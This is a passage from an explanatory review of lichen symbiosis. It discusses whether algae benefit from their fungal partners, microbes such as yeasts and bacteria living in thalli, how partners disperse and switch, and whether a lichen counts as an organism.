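How much an alga gains may depend on which fungus it lives with. Schulz and colleagues collected two species of *Umbilicaria*, lichens that grow on rock, from one site in the mountains of central Spain. Both species contained the same two kinds of the alga *Trebouxia*. Judging by the light given off by their chlorophyll, both algae photosynthesised better in *Umbilicaria hispanica* than in *Umbilicaria pustulata*. One of them also performed differently with two genetic lineages of *Umbilicaria hispanica*. An alga that lives with several fungi might therefore occupy more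 kinds of places than with one. But the researchers used thawed samples, and an alga that photosynthesises well does not necessarily leave more descendants, especially if the fungus takes much of the sugar.

The two sides agree on many of the facts but compare the algae with different alternatives. An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 algal cells start the year in each of four situations.

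| Situation | Cells that survive | Cells left by each survivor | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damp bark, alone | 50 | 8 | 400 |
| Damp bark, in a lichen | 90 | 2 | 180 |
| Sunny wall, alone | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Sunny wall, in a lichen | 90 | 2 | 180 |

Whether the fungus benefits the algae depends on what is measured. Judged by growth per surviving cell, it harms them in both places, since free cells leave four times as many descendants. Judged by survival, it helps them in both. Judged by the total number of descendants, the algae do better alone on the bark but better in a lichen on the wall.

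The best measure of evolutionary benefit is the total number of descendants, counted beyond the first year. Lichen algae have no known structures for leaving the thallus by themselves. Biologists think they get out when the thallus breaks, the fungus decays or an animal eats the lichen, and some also travel with the fungus in small fragments. If only one in 50 of the algae in the lichen on the wall ever escaped or reached a new thallus, the 180 would shrink to about 4. The free cells would then do better even on the wall, if all 8 went on to multiply. Slow growth in the thallus or a thicker algal layer after fertilising can't show which group leaves more descendants.

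The fungus can also change conditions for free-living algae. Sørensen and colleagues describe a mathematical model by Law and Dieckmann in which one species captures and exploits another. Free-living members of the exploited species must divert resources to avoiding capture. If they divert enough, captives can leave more descendants than free-living members, and selection can then favour vertical transmission. Sørensen and colleagues count the result as a mutualism because both species now do better together than apart.

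In this model, the exploited species does better in the relationship than it would living free beside the exploiter, but it would do best if the exploiter did not exist. The model is general, so to apply it to lichens, biologists would need evidence that avoiding fungi substantially reduces the fitness of free algae.

### Looser partnerships

Some fungi live with algae without depending on them. In *Alcobiosis, an algal-fungal association on the threshold of lichenisation* (2023), Vondrák, Svoboda and colleagues studied fungi that form flat crusts on wood and bark. Many of these crusts have a green layer of living algae inside or just beneath them. They named such partnerships alcobioses and found nine species of fungus living this way with three species of algae.

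The algae under the crusts seemed healthy, and their photosynthesis was about as efficient as that of free algae growing next to them. In one alcobiosis, found on elder bushes, the crust also blocked a good deal of light, which may protect the algae in sunny places.

To see whether the fungi were feeding on the algae, the researchers kept samples for up to 18 hours in air enriched with carbon-13, a heavier form of carbon. They looked for the carbon-13 in sugar alcohols made by the algae and in mannitol made by the fungi. In two ordinary lichens tested for comparison, carbon-13 reached the fungus within two hours. Among the alcobioses, they found clear transfer only in the one on elder, from the alga *Desmococcus olivaceus* to the fungus *Lyomyces sambuci*. In that pair, fungal threads sometimes wrap tightly around small groups of algal cells. In a more typical pair, the algae took up plenty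 of carbon-13, but the fungal mannitol contained no more of it than usual.

All nine fungi can live without algae, most of them probably by breaking down dead wood. Even the *Lyomyces* fungus, which receives carbon from its algae, sometimes grows without them. Whether the algae benefit is also uncertain. Their healthy photosynthesis is evidence against serious harm, but the researchers did not measure how much the algae reproduced under the crusts and in the open. At the sites they visited, the *Coccomyxa* in most of the alcobioses seemed to grow only in or under crusts, which might mean that it needs the shelter. However, other researchers had found an almost identical *Coccomyxa* living free on bark elsewhere.

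Vondrák and colleagues call an association a lichen if the fungus depends on the photobiont for food, does it no obvious harm and contains it within the fungal body, and if neither partner can usually last long alone. Alcobioses meet the conditions on harm and containment, and the pair on elder partly meets the one on food. Because the fungus only has to do the photobiont no obvious harm, an association could qualify as a lichen without being a mutualism. The condition that neither partner can usually last long alone is hard to apply to lichens whose algae are common outside them.

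In alcobioses, fungi can house algae without feeding on them, or feed on them to some extent without depending on them. These associations may resemble early stages in the evolution of lichens, but living examples cannot show whether fungi sheltered algae or fed on them first. Alcobioses also will not necessarily evolve into lichens.

### Editing the fungus

Most of the evidence comes from observing intact lichens or growing the partners separately. A more direct test would disable one fungal gene and see what happens to the algae. This has been difficult because lichen fungi grow slowly and do not readily take up new DNA.

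*Establishment of an Efficient CRISPR-Cas9-Mediated Gene Disruption System in the Lichen-Forming Fungus* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) describes a faster method for disabling genes in *Umbilicaria muhlenbergii*. The researchers used CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to disable a gene called *UmSOM1* by inserting a marker into it. The method succeeded in 65 per cent of the fungal colonies that had taken up the marker, compared with 28 per cent for the older method, and it produced about three times as many colonies to choose from. They then disabled five more genes, with success rates from 34 to 64 per cent.

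This fungus is useful because it usually grows alone as separate, yeast-like cells, but contact with a suitable alga makes it form chains of long cells, which can touch more of the alga's surface. Researchers had already deleted three genes that affect both this change and the fungus's interaction with algae. Without *UmSOM1*, the fungus formed chains even when no alga was present, grew poorly and turned brown. Wang and colleagues have not yet reported growing any of their new mutants with algae.

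Biologists could now disable the genes that the fungus uses to take up ribitol or make siderophores, then combine the edited fungus with algae. If the algae grew worse beside a fungus that could not make siderophores, and recovered when researchers added ferrichrome, that would be good evidence that they rely on the fungus for iron. If they multiplied faster beside a fungus that could not take up ribitol, that would indicate that losing this sugar to the fungus normally slows their growth. Either result would need checking, because a fungus short of iron or sugar may also build a poor thallus, which could itself harm the algae.

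Such experiments will be slow, because growing a complete lichen from separate partners in the laboratory takes from several months to several years. Researchers have so far disabled chosen genes in only one lichen fungus, *Umbilicaria muhlenbergii*. To confirm what the orange lichen's ferrichrome gene does, Happacher and colleagues had to put it into a mould that does not form lichens. Gene editing can show which fungal genes help or restrain the algae inside a thallus, but to learn whether the algae gain overall, researchers would still have to count the descendants of free-living algae in the same places.

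## Which other microbes belong to a lichen?

Besides its main fungus and photobiont, a lichen thallus has bacteria and other fungi living on and inside it, and researchers have also found viruses there. Hawksworth and Grube (2020), in *Lichens redefined as complex ecosystems*, trace reports of lichen-dwelling fungi back to before the dual hypothesis, including one by William Nylander in 1857. Lichenologists long treated these fungi as parasites or temporary inhabitants, but a discovery in 2016 made many of them reconsider.

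### Two colours and a hidden yeast

*Bryoria* lichens hang from trees like coarse hair. For 90 years lichenologists distinguished the dark brown *Bryoria fremontii* from the yellowish *Bryoria tortuosa*, which gets its colour from a poison called vulpinic acid. But DNA comparisons showed no consistent difference between the two in either the main fungus or the alga.

Toby Spribille and colleagues tried to explain the colour difference in a 2016 paper, reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom's *Lichen takes more than two to tango*. They suspected that the same partners were using their genes differently. They collected six brown and nine yellow thalli in Montana, none with visible parasites, and sequenced their RNA to see which genes were active. Gene activity in the main fungus and the alga hardly differed between the colours. But when they looked at RNA from all fungi, they found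 506 sequences that were more abundant in the yellow thalli. Most came from a basidiomycete, from the group that includes most mushrooms. The main fungus of *Bryoria* is an ascomycete, from the group that includes morels.

The researchers then searched other lichens using PCR, a method that copies a chosen stretch of DNA many times and so can detect very rare cells. They found relatives of the new fungus in 52 lichen genera from six continents, including 42 of the 56 genera they sampled in the Parmeliaceae, the large family that includes *Bryoria*. Each lichen species they tested growing beside *Bryoria* in Montana had its own strain.

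They could not identify the cells with an ordinary microscope, so they made fluorescent probes that bind to the fungus's RNA. The cells that lit up were round yeasts, 3 to 4 thousandths of a millimetre across, in the outermost part of the cortex, the lichen's protective skin. Yellow thalli had more of them.

Spribille and colleagues proposed that many common lichens consist of two fungi and a photobiont. They suggested that the yeast might help build the cortex, which would explain why lichens grown in the laboratory from one fungus and one alga usually develop a poor cortex. They also thought the yeast might make the vulpinic acid or prompt the main fungus to make it. But it was equally possible that the yeast thrives wherever the acid is plentiful, and nobody yet knew which genes make the acid.

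Some popular accounts reported these suggestions as findings. A NASA news item by Huynh called the yeast a "third essential constituent", and the introduction to the Science in the Classroom edition described it as the builder of the outer cortex. The experiments had not removed the yeast from any lichen, so they could not show that a lichen needs it.

A microbe might count as part of a lichen on at least four grounds: it is present in some thalli of that kind, it is present in all of them, it is specific to that kind of lichen (it lives nowhere else), or the lichen needs it. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a flea that lives only on hedgehogs is specific to them, but no hedgehog needs it. The 2016 work gave strong evidence that the yeasts were present and some evidence that they were specific.

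### How many lichens have the yeasts?

In *A taxonomically broad metagenomic survey of 339 species spanning 57 families*, Lendemer, Keepers and colleagues (2019) looked for the yeasts in a much wider range of lichens. They collected 413 samples in the southern Appalachian Mountains and sequenced all the DNA in each one instead of using PCR. This produced metagenomes, which are mixtures of DNA fragments from everything in a sample. They compared the fragments with seven known yeast sequences and found matches in only nine of the 339 species (2.7 per cent), six of which belonged to the Parmeliaceae.

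Lendemer and colleagues accepted that they could have missed rare yeasts. They argued that uneven sequencing was not the cause, because they had used the same amount of data from each sample. But that amount could still have been too little to detect rare yeasts in any of the samples.

Five years later, Tagirdzhanova, Saary and colleagues (2024) reanalysed 437 metagenomes, including the Appalachian ones, in *Microbial occurrence and symbiont detection in a global sample of lichen metagenomes*. Their software sorted the DNA fragments into groups that each seemed to come from one organism, then assembled each group into a genome. After removing duplicates, they had 1,000 genomes, of which 674 came from bacteria, 294 from fungi and 32 from algae.

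The algae provide a check on the method because they are visible under a microscope. Most of the lichens have green algae as photobionts, yet the researchers recovered a usable algal genome from only a small fraction of the samples. In 88 of the Appalachian samples, they could not even recover the genome of the main fungus, which makes up most of the lichen.

A rough calculation shows why sequencing can easily miss a yeast. Suppose that sequencing reads each letter of the main fungus's genome five times on average, about as often as in the nine Appalachian samples with yeasts. Tagirdzhanova and colleagues estimate that it typically reads the yeasts' genomes about a hundredth as often, which here means 0.05 times per letter. Only about 5 per cent of the yeast's genome would then appear in the data. The researchers counted a genome as present only if the data covered more than half of it, so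 they would have missed this yeast.

Algal genomes are also hard to recover because they are large and because one thallus often contains several similar strains of *Trebouxia*, whose fragments are difficult for the software to separate.

A more sensitive method is to search for a marker gene that each cell carries in many copies. If the yeast in the example had 50 copies, the sequencer would read the gene 2.5 times on average. (This also means that the Appalachian yeasts were not necessarily abundant. In a few samples the yeast sequences had about as many readings as the main fungus's genome, but they came from a gene with many copies.)

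Tagirdzhanova and colleagues searched for such marker genes in the 375 samples that had yielded at least one genome. They found the class of green algae that includes *Trebouxia* in 99 per cent of the samples, and the cystobasidiomycetes, the class of the 2016 yeasts, in about 30 per cent. They found the tremellomycetes, another class with yeast stages, in 62 per cent. Within the Parmeliaceae, they found cystobasidiomycetes in 41 per cent of samples, still well below the 75 per cent found with PCR.

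Many samples with plenty of sequence data contained no trace of the yeasts, and Tagirdzhanova and colleagues think these lichens really lack them. They warn against using the whole collection to estimate how often a microbe is missing, because the amount of data per sample varies about a millionfold. The yeasts are therefore much more widespread than 2.7 per cent suggests, but probably not in every lichen.

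However, detecting a microbe's marker gene in a lichen does not prove that the microbe is a partner. The same search detected green algae of *Trebouxia*'s class in 60 of 61 samples from lichens whose known photobionts are cyanobacteria or a different kind of green alga. Some of these algae may be overlooked secondary partners, but others may be stray cells on the surface.

### Partners or parasites?

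If the yeasts were partners like the algae, we might expect each lichen species to have its own kinds of yeast. Mark, Laanisto and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Contrasting co‐occurrence patterns of photobiont and cystobasidiomycete yeast*, using PCR on six common tree-dwelling lichens from 25 sites in Switzerland and Estonia. In a commentary on the study, Hawksworth and Grube report that the yeasts were frequent but much less closely tied to particular lichens than the algae were. The lichens had the same or closely related lineages of the alga *Trebouxia* over long distances, but their yeasts differed markedly between the two countries.

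Other surveys give mixed evidence on how closely yeasts are tied to particular lichens. Černajová and Škaloud (2019) examined 27 European species of *Cladonia*, the genus that includes reindeer lichens, and found yeasts unlike any that earlier studies had reported. One yeast family, the Microsporomycetaceae, seemed to be closely tied to these lichens. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) set out to test that link in *Biodiversity of Basidiomycetous Yeasts Associated with Cladonia rei Lichen in Japan*, and described a new species of the family. But *Peltigera lichens as sources of uncharacterized cultured basidiomycete yeasts* (2024) reported two yeast species in all four of the *Peltigera* lichens sampled, so at least some yeasts are not specific to one lichen host.

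*Amplicon sequencing reveals host-associated lineages of Cystobasidiomycetes (Basidiomycota, Pucciniomycotina) in Arthoniales* (2026) reports yeast lineages associated with particular hosts in this mostly crust-forming order of lichens, but finds no link between the yeasts and thallus structure. That counts against a general role for yeasts in building lichens, although they could still affect the cortex of *Bryoria* and its relatives.

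The mycologist Franz Oberwinkler rejected the idea of a third partner, arguing in 2017 that the yeasts were "the vegetative propagules of mycoparasites", cells that spread fungi living as parasites on other fungi. Some of the yeasts' relatives do live this way. *Living in each other's pockets* (2026) describes how many tremellomycetes alternate between single yeast cells and threads, and several kinds of cystobasidiomycete cause galls (swellings) on lichens. Spribille and colleagues had themselves used their probes to link the yeast stage to galls on the lichen *Hypogymnia physodes*.

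This makes parasitism plausible for at least some of the yeasts, and Lendemer and colleagues raised the possibility that they parasitize particular lichens when conditions suit them. But most lichen-dwelling cystobasidiomycetes cause no visible symptoms. A fungus that forms a gall in one thallus might live as a harmless yeast in another, and relatives of a parasite need not be parasites. Lendemer and colleagues also mention later evidence that some basidiomycetes once thought to parasitize the main fungus associate with the algae instead.

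The yeasts might help the lichen by adding material to the matrix that holds its cells together. *Predicted Input of Uncultured Fungal Symbionts to a Lichen Symbiosis* (2021) compares the genomes of three fungi from a lichen: the main fungus, a cystobasidiomycete and a *Tremella*. The last two have genes like those that a related yeast uses to make a slimy capsule. But the main fungus has enzymes from the same families, so it might not need the yeasts' help.

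An experiment could settle whether the yeast improves the cortex. Researchers would combine the main fungus and alga in sterile conditions, add the yeast to half the cultures and compare the thalli. Spribille and colleagues could not grow their yeast, but Černajová and Škaloud obtained seven yeast cultures from *Cladonia*, which may therefore be a better lichen to start with. Stahl and Bonnier grew complete lichens in the nineteenth century, but their work does not settle the question. Bonnier, for instance, collected his algae outdoors and could have brought in yeasts or bacteria without noticing.

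### The bacteria

Bacteria are found in lichens more consistently than yeasts are. In Tagirdzhanova and colleagues' survey, four families accounted for as many of the bacterial finds as the other 71 families combined. The marker-gene test detected the two most common, the Acetobacteraceae and the Beijerinckiaceae, in 99 and 97 per cent of the samples, respectively. The same four families were also the most common in 243 newer metagenomes that the researchers checked.

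A bacterial family can contain many species with different habits, so these figures do not mean that every lichen has the same bacterium. Genomes from the most common genus, *Lichenihabitans*, appeared in 99 samples, and genomes from its most widespread species appeared in 52. The true numbers are probably higher because genomes are easy to miss.

Some of these bacteria may live on the lichen without benefiting it. Many have genes for taking up sugar alcohols, which green algae pass to the main fungus. One of the four families has many enzymes that can break down fungal cell walls, and its members may feed on living or dead fungus. Samples can also include bacteria from the surroundings, but those that turn up repeatedly in separate studies are unlikely to be contaminants.

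Biologists have suspected since the 1930s that lichen bacteria other than cyanobacteria also supply nitrogen. Tagirdzhanova and colleagues found almost no support for this. Among these bacteria, they found the key gene for capturing nitrogen from the air in only one sample, though rare bacteria they missed, or bacteria in lichens they didn't survey, could also carry it. Genes for making siderophores, molecules that bind iron, were also rare in these bacteria.

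Vitamins are a more promising possibility. Most of the main fungi seem unable to make biotin, a B vitamin they need to live. Of the 63 nearly complete bacterial genomes examined closely, 27 had the genes for the later steps in making biotin (enzymes for an early step vary too much to search for easily). The bacteria might also get vitamins from algae, because none of these bacteria had all the genes for making thiamine, another B vitamin, from scratch, and some algae did.

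Tagirdzhanova and colleagues looked for samples with good genomes from a main fungus, a photobiont and a common bacterium, to see whether the right partners occur together. Only 16 of the 437 samples qualified. In 13 of them, the fungus lacked the genes to make biotin, but both an alga and a bacterium in the same sample seemed able to make it.

These results show that bacteria could feed the fungus, but that the fungus may not need them to. Earlier work found that the alga in *Peltigera aphthosa*, the lichen of the Swedish fertiliser experiment, releases large amounts of biotin inside the thallus. The bacteria may also be too few to supply much. Tagirdzhanova and colleagues know of no study showing that the fungus and photobiont depend on bacteria for anything.

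*Functional redundancy and stability support the resilience of the Evernia prunastri holobiont* (2026), a paper on the shrubby lichen oakmoss, treats the microbiome as an integrated part of the lichen, but acknowledges that biologists still know much more about which microbes live in lichens than about what they do there. According to Tagirdzhanova (2025), at least some yeasts and bacteria are stably associated with lichens, but biologists still believe that the main fungus plays the major role in building the thallus.

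### Fungi that live on lichens

Biologists have named about 2,300 species of fungi that live on lichens, and most live nowhere else. Many feed on the lichen, and some kill parts of it. *Telogalla olivieri* causes galls on the orange *Xanthoria parietina*. The swollen tissue contains the lichen's own fungus and algae and still produces the orange pigment. So the parasite can change the lichen's shape locally, but Hawksworth and Grube stress that the main fungus still determines the overall structure.

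Other fungi live inside lichens without visible effects. Researchers have reported up to 48 of these fungi from a single lichen species, mostly from families and genera that also live inside plants. Fernández-Mendoza (2017) found that the fungal communities of lichens overlap heavily and include generalists from the surroundings, fungi that regularly live on or in lichens, and short-term visitors.

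A fungus's position in or on a lichen may help show whether it is a resident or a visitor. Hakobjanyan, Melekhin and colleagues (2025), in *Mycobiomes of Six Lichen Species from the Russian Subarctic*, shook pieces of the lichen *Nephromopsis nivalis* with fine silica grains to scrape fungi off the surface, which reduced the diversity of fungi they detected by 30 to 50 per cent. Many of the fungi were evidently on the outside, but microbes there can still matter to a lichen. Tagirdzhanova and colleagues object to washing for this reason, and the yeasts reported in 2016 live in the jelly-like outer layer that washing can remove.

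Some lichens begin life on other lichens. Nimis, Pittao and colleagues counted 189 such species among 3,005 that occur or could occur in Italy (*The ecology of lichenicolous lichens*, 2024). Most live on dry, sunny rocks, where a germinating spore has little time to find an alga. The young fungus takes algal cells from its host and later builds its own thallus. The host does not depend on the fungus, though the fungus may need the host to get started.

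| Microbe | Present? | Always present? | Specific to the lichen? | Does the lichen need it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alga or cyanobacterium that feeds the fungus | Yes | Yes, but the strain can vary | Often not: many lichens share strains, and many algae also live free | Yes, for sugar |
| Cystobasidiomycete yeasts | In many lichens | Probably not | Disputed, and probably varies | Not shown |
| The commonest bacterial families | Yes | Nearly, as families but not as single species | Mostly not: many species occur in several lichens | Not shown, though biotin is a possibility |
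| Lichen-dwelling fungi | In many lichens | No | Many are | No known case, and some do harm |

Algae, the least disputed partners, often live in more than one kind of lichen, while some parasites live on only one. Specificity is therefore a poor test of partnership, although it may indicate a long shared history. Presence on every lichen is also weak evidence, since a microbe that lives throughout the surroundings will be on every lichen anyway.

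Need is the strongest reason to count a microbe as part of a lichen, but it can be hard to tie that need to a particular species. If a fungus must get biotin from other organisms, and an alga or any of several bacteria can supply it, the fungus doesn't need any particular one of them. Tagirdzhanova and colleagues therefore suggest that what a microbe does may matter more than which species it is or whether it also lives outside lichens. The same applies to the photobiont, because a fungus may be able to use several strains of alga but needs at least one.

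### Is a lichen an ecosystem?

Hawksworth and Grube proposed an end to the argument over how many partners are essential. They redefined a lichen as a self-sustaining ecosystem formed by an outer fungus, one or more photosynthetic partners outside the fungus's cells, and "an indeterminate number of other microscopic organisms". They also called the lichen a holobiont, a term biologists dispute applying to animals and plants as well.

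Allen and Lendemer point out in *A Call To Reconceptualize Lichen Symbioses* that what looks like a single lichen can contain several genetically distinct strains of the main fungus and several photobionts, variation that the older picture of one fungus and one alga leaves out. They want biologists to study lichens as food webs, tracing nutrients through the whole community.

In *The disadvantages of current proposals to redefine lichens*, Sanders (2023) defends the older definition, which mentions only the outer fungus and the photosynthetic partners it houses. He observes that plants and animals also carry communities of microbes, but biologists have not redefined plants or animals because of this discovery. Biologists still know little about what most of the additional microbes in lichens do, and he thinks including them in the definition would blur the difference between lichens and other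 ecosystems. Hawksworth and Grube (2024) replied to his criticism in *Reflections on lichens as ecosystems*.

Sanders's comparison is persuasive on the question of what the word "lichen" should cover. A biologist can study a dog's gut bacteria without counting them as part of the dog, and can study a lichen's yeasts in the same way. The ecosystem definition also keeps much of the old distinction, because it requires a fungus and a photosynthetic partner but no particular yeast or bacterium.

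The choice matters more when deciding whether a lichen is an organism. An ecosystem can include parasites, so the gall-forming *Telogalla* is part of the orange lichen if the lichen is everything living in the thallus. Under Queller and Strassmann's definition, an organism's parts must have evolved to benefit one another, which would exclude the parasite. Biologists could call the whole community an ecosystem and still ask whether the main fungus and its photobiont form an organism within it. To count a bacterium as part of that organism, they would have to show that it evolved to help its partners, not merely that it leaks a vitamin they can use.

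## Does a lichen reproduce as a unit?

A new lichen needs both a fungus and a photobiont, but they do not have to arrive together. The fungus releases spores into the air from its fruiting bodies. Most spores carry no algae, so the fungus that grows from one has to meet a suitable photobiont near where the spore landed.

Many lichens also shed small packets that contain both partners. Soredia are powdery grains, each made of a few photobiont cells wrapped in fungal threads. Isidia are tiny outgrowths of the thallus that have their own outer layer and snap off. Some packets also carry bacteria from the parent thallus. The photobiont is transmitted vertically when it travels in a packet and horizontally when it joins a fungus that grew from a spore.

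Many species spread both by packets or fragments and by spores. Andersson, Isaksson and Libby (2022), in *Multi-species multicellular life cycles*, argue that packets and fragments let a lichen colonise new places faster, while spores add genetic variation because the fungus usually produces them sexually. Spores also allow new pairings, but *Complex Interaction Networks Among Cyanolichens of a Tropical Biodiversity Hotspot* points out that a spore may never meet a compatible partner.

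The fungus of the large tree-dwelling lichen *Lobaria pulmonaria* lives with only one species of alga, and no other lichen in the area covered by *Discovery of long‐distance gamete dispersal in a lichen‐forming ascomycete* could supply that alga. The spores can travel far, yet few young lichens became established on thousands of trees over a decade. A shortage of the alga would explain this, although the study did not test that explanation directly.

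Some lichens release algae with their spores. Stahl's *Endocarpon* does this, and *Airborne ascospore discharge with co‐dispersal of attached epihymenial algae* (Sanders and Brisky, 2022) reports it in lichens that grow on leaves in southern Florida. The Florida species have a layer of algae on top of their fruiting bodies, and the spores carry some of the algae with them as they shoot out. This is probably useful on a leaf, which may fall before a spore released alone can find an algal partner and grow into a lichen that produces spores.

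### Specificity, selectivity and switching

Suppose a fungus can form a lichen with algae A, B or C, but not with D. This range of possible partners is its specificity. If A and B are equally common on a rock but nine out of ten thalli there contain A, the fungus is selective. Switching means changing partners, either during the life of one thallus or over generations of a lineage.

To study specificity, biologists usually read a short stretch of DNA from each partner in many thalli and list the pairs they find. The list is a minimum, since more sampling may reveal more partners. It also depends on the sequencing method. Ordinary sequencing usually detects only the most common alga in a thallus, while metabarcoding, which reads many copies of a marker gene from the same sample, also detects the rare ones. In *The Impact of Visible Symptoms of Thallus Damage on the Phycobiota*, Pazos, Moya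 and colleagues (2026) used both methods on nine tree-dwelling lichens in eastern Spain.

Selectivity is harder to measure because researchers must also find out which algae were available at the site. They can look for switching within a lifetime by comparing young and old thalli, and for switching over longer periods by comparing the family trees of the fungi and the algae. The two trees should branch in much the same way if the partners have always dispersed together. *Phylogenetic congruence of lichenised fungi and algae is affected by spatial scale* notes that most green photobionts also live outside lichens, which is likely to weaken the match.

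### Four sets of partners in *Cladonia*

The largest of these surveys covered reindeer lichens and other species of *Cladonia*. For *Promiscuity in Lichens Follows Clear Rules*, Škvorová, Černajová and colleagues (2022) collected 1,120 thalli from 56 sites across Europe and identified both partners in 1,062 of them. They sorted the fungi into 181 groups and the algae into 18, each roughly equivalent to a species. Using a computer program, they then found four clusters of fungi and algae that paired mainly with one another.

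In 929 thalli, about seven in eight, both partners belonged to the same cluster. This figure partly reflects the method, because the program draws the clusters to contain as many pairings as possible. The clusters also differed in climate and soil, which is better evidence because the program did not use those data. Two clusters occurred in similar climates, but one grew on distinctly more acid soil. Another pair had similar soils but differed in temperature. Climate alone accounted for 13 per cent of the variation between clusters, climate and soil jointly for another 12 per cent, and geography for only 2 per cent.

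Škvorová and colleagues concluded that *Cladonia* fungi mostly switch between algae with similar needs, so they generally cannot spread into new conditions by taking up algae already suited to them. Biologists had often assumed that a fungus could do this. Only four of the 181 fungi had partners from three different clusters. Two of these four used algae from a single cluster at any one site. They may have selected the alga best suited to the site or taken the only one there. The results cannot show which, because the researchers did not survey the free-living algae in the soil.

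### Do lichens change algae as they age?

*Protoparmeliopsis muralis* is a greyish-green lichen, common in towns, that spreads mainly by spores. *The diverse world within* tested the prediction that its young thalli would contain whatever algae were nearby, while older ones would contain a single preferred alga. The study sampled more than 100 thalli from one hill in the Czech Republic, ranging in area from about 0.02 to 117 square millimetres, and used size as a stand-in for age.

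Metabarcoding found 64 species of algae, 43 of which biologists already knew as lichen photobionts. Contrary to the hypothesis, the larger thalli contained more species. The smallest often had only *Trebouxia incrustata*, the most common alga overall. In ten thalli, the genus *Trebouxia* made up at most 26 per cent of the algal DNA, although earlier studies had always found it to be the main photobiont of this lichen.

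Larger thalli may contain more algal species because they have more room for algae, whatever their age. The researchers also took pieces from several parts of each large thallus, which could have added species. Some of the species they detected may not be photobionts. They found DNA from the alga *Coccomyxa* in 37 of 100 samples, but saw its cells in only two of about 50 other thalli that they sliced. Fungal threads surrounded the cells in those two, so at least some *Coccomyxa* lives inside the lichen and not just on its surface.

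An earlier study of *Ramalina farinacea* found the opposite pattern, with fewer kinds of algae in older thalli. This species spreads mainly by soredia, which may preserve existing pairings, but it also has a different shape and was studied in a warmer climate. Neither study followed the same thalli over time.

The evidence for switching algae is clearer in *Diploschistes muscorum*, which starts life on *Cladonia* lichens. Young thalli contain *Asterochloris*, their host's alga. Once the fungus has formed a separate thallus, it contains a *Trebouxia* species instead.

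### Sharing algae

Biologists call lichens that share a photobiont a guild. In *Composition, structure and robustness of Lichen guilds*, Duran-Nebreda and Valverde (2023) used 206 publications to map a network of 1,311 pairings between 926 fungi and 156 photobionts. On average, a fungus had 1.4 recorded partners and a photobiont had 8.4. One photobiont occurred with 75 fungi, while no fungus had more than nine photobionts. The average for fungi is probably too low, because researchers have sampled many species only a few times and often looked only for the main alga.

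The members of a guild compete for space, but they can also help one another by spreading the algae they share. A soredium that lands on bark and fails to grow into a lichen may leave live algae behind, which a spore of another species can then use. The orange *Xanthoria parietina* makes neither soredia nor isidia, and its young thalli can take algae from the soredia of other lichens. It can live with a less suitable alga for some time but needs its preferred species to develop fully.

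How often this happens is unclear. *Photobiont Relationships and Phylogenetic History of Dermatocarpon luridum var. luridum* treats the idea that soredia and isidia supply algae to other lichens as a hypothesis. Free-living algae are another possible source, and the alga in that study can survive at least two months without water.

Even lichens that rarely or never use spores share algae. *Sharing of photobionts in sympatric populations of Thamnolia and Cetraria lichens* found the same photobionts in two distantly related lichens that both spread mostly as fragments. Their fungi might occasionally travel alone and pick up local algae, or established thalli might take in new ones, though the paper says nobody had proved that they do. The extra algae in large *Protoparmeliopsis* thalli make such uptake more likely but do not prove it.

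### One lichen at two heights

If different pairings suit different places, a lichen's partners might also behave differently from place to place. Valim, Otte and Schmitt (2025) tested this with the rock lichen *Umbilicaria pustulata* in *Fungal and algal lichen symbionts show different transcriptional expression patterns*. They collected four thalli from a hot, dry site at 166 metres in Sardinia and four from a cooler, wetter one at 1,250 metres. The fungus was the same species at both sites, although the two populations differed genetically. The algae were two different species of *Trebouxia*.

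The researchers kept all the thalli in the same conditions in a growth chamber for three days, then in darkness, before measuring gene activity. Activity differed between the two sites in 800 fungal genes (9 per cent of those measured) and 6,640 algal genes (38 per cent). Genes for transporting sugar were among those that differed most in both partners. The partners may therefore pass sugar between them differently in the two pairings, but Valim and colleagues did not measure the sugar itself.

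The larger difference in the algae is not surprising, since they belonged to separate species. It may also be partly an artefact. No genome was available for the high-altitude alga, so the researchers matched the RNA of both algae to the genome of a third species, which may resemble one more closely than the other. Each site also had its own alga and type of fungus, so the experiment could not separate the effect of the pairing from the effect of the site.

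According to Valim and colleagues, this lichen reproduces only asexually, so we would expect its partners to stay together. Yet the alga changes with altitude. The fungus may have switched algae as it spread up or down the mountain. Alternatively, packets of fungus with either alga may reach both heights, but only those with the pairing suited to that height survive. In that case, natural selection would be acting on whole lichens rather than on fungi and algae separately.

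### Shared and separate fates

Joint dispersal aligns the partners' interests because each reaches a new place only if the other does. Suppose, for illustration, that a thallus with an ordinary algal strain sheds 100 soredia that grow into new lichens. A second strain keeps more of its sugar, so its thallus produces only 50. If the algae can disperse only in soredia, the second strain leaves half as many descendants and selection removes it. But if 80 of its cells can also escape and join other fungi, it reaches 130 new lichens and spreads, even though every fungus that takes it in does worse.

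Joint dispersal does not remove all conflict, because one thallus can contain several algal strains. Suppose a thallus with two ordinary strains sheds 100 soredia, 50 carrying only one strain and 50 carrying only the other. If one strain becomes greedy, the thallus might shed only 80 soredia, with the greedy strain in 60 of them. That strain gains within the thallus but, like a mutant cell line in a siphonophore, does worse in the next generation, when its soredia grow into thalli with only greedy algae. Queller and Strassmann make the general point that joint transmission is rarely perfect and usually not enough by itself, so partners also need some way of limiting conflict.

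A fungus that can switch algae has a different advantage. It doesn't have to wait for useful mutations in its current alga, and it may get a partner already adapted to local conditions. The *Cladonia* survey suggests that this works only within limits. Switching also lets a fungus outlive its association with a particular alga, and lets the alga's relatives prosper with other fungi. Andersson and colleagues argue that a repeated risk of failing to find a partner favours species that can manage alone or use any of several partners. Both abilities make it less likely that one fungus and one alga will come to depend entirely on each other.

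### Organisms without joint reproduction

In their lecture slides, Queller and Strassmann include lichens on their graph of cooperation and conflict between species. They then use lichens to illustrate what an organism can lack, including development from one cell and the joint transmission of its parts' genes, whether over a few generations or over evolutionary time. These examples make sense only if lichens are organisms. *Some theoretical insights into the hologenome theory of evolution* observes that Queller and Strassmann's definition of an organism does not depend on how the parts are inherited.

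*Contextual organismality* cites a stricter standard from other biologists, which requires partners to depend on each other and always pass together from parent to offspring. Lichens that spread by spores fail it, as do those whose algae can easily live alone.

Queller and Strassmann (2016) come closer to this view when they explain how organisms evolve from several species. They suggest that this may require both some joint transmission and mechanisms that reduce conflict. A lichen that spreads only by spores lacks joint transmission, though the fungus's control over algal growth may limit conflict. But Queller and Strassmann also warn, in discussing animals and their microbes, that control by a host might make the microbes more like slaves than parts of an organism. The same doubt applies to lichens as long as biologists don't know whether the algae benefit.

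### Is a lichen a Darwinian individual?
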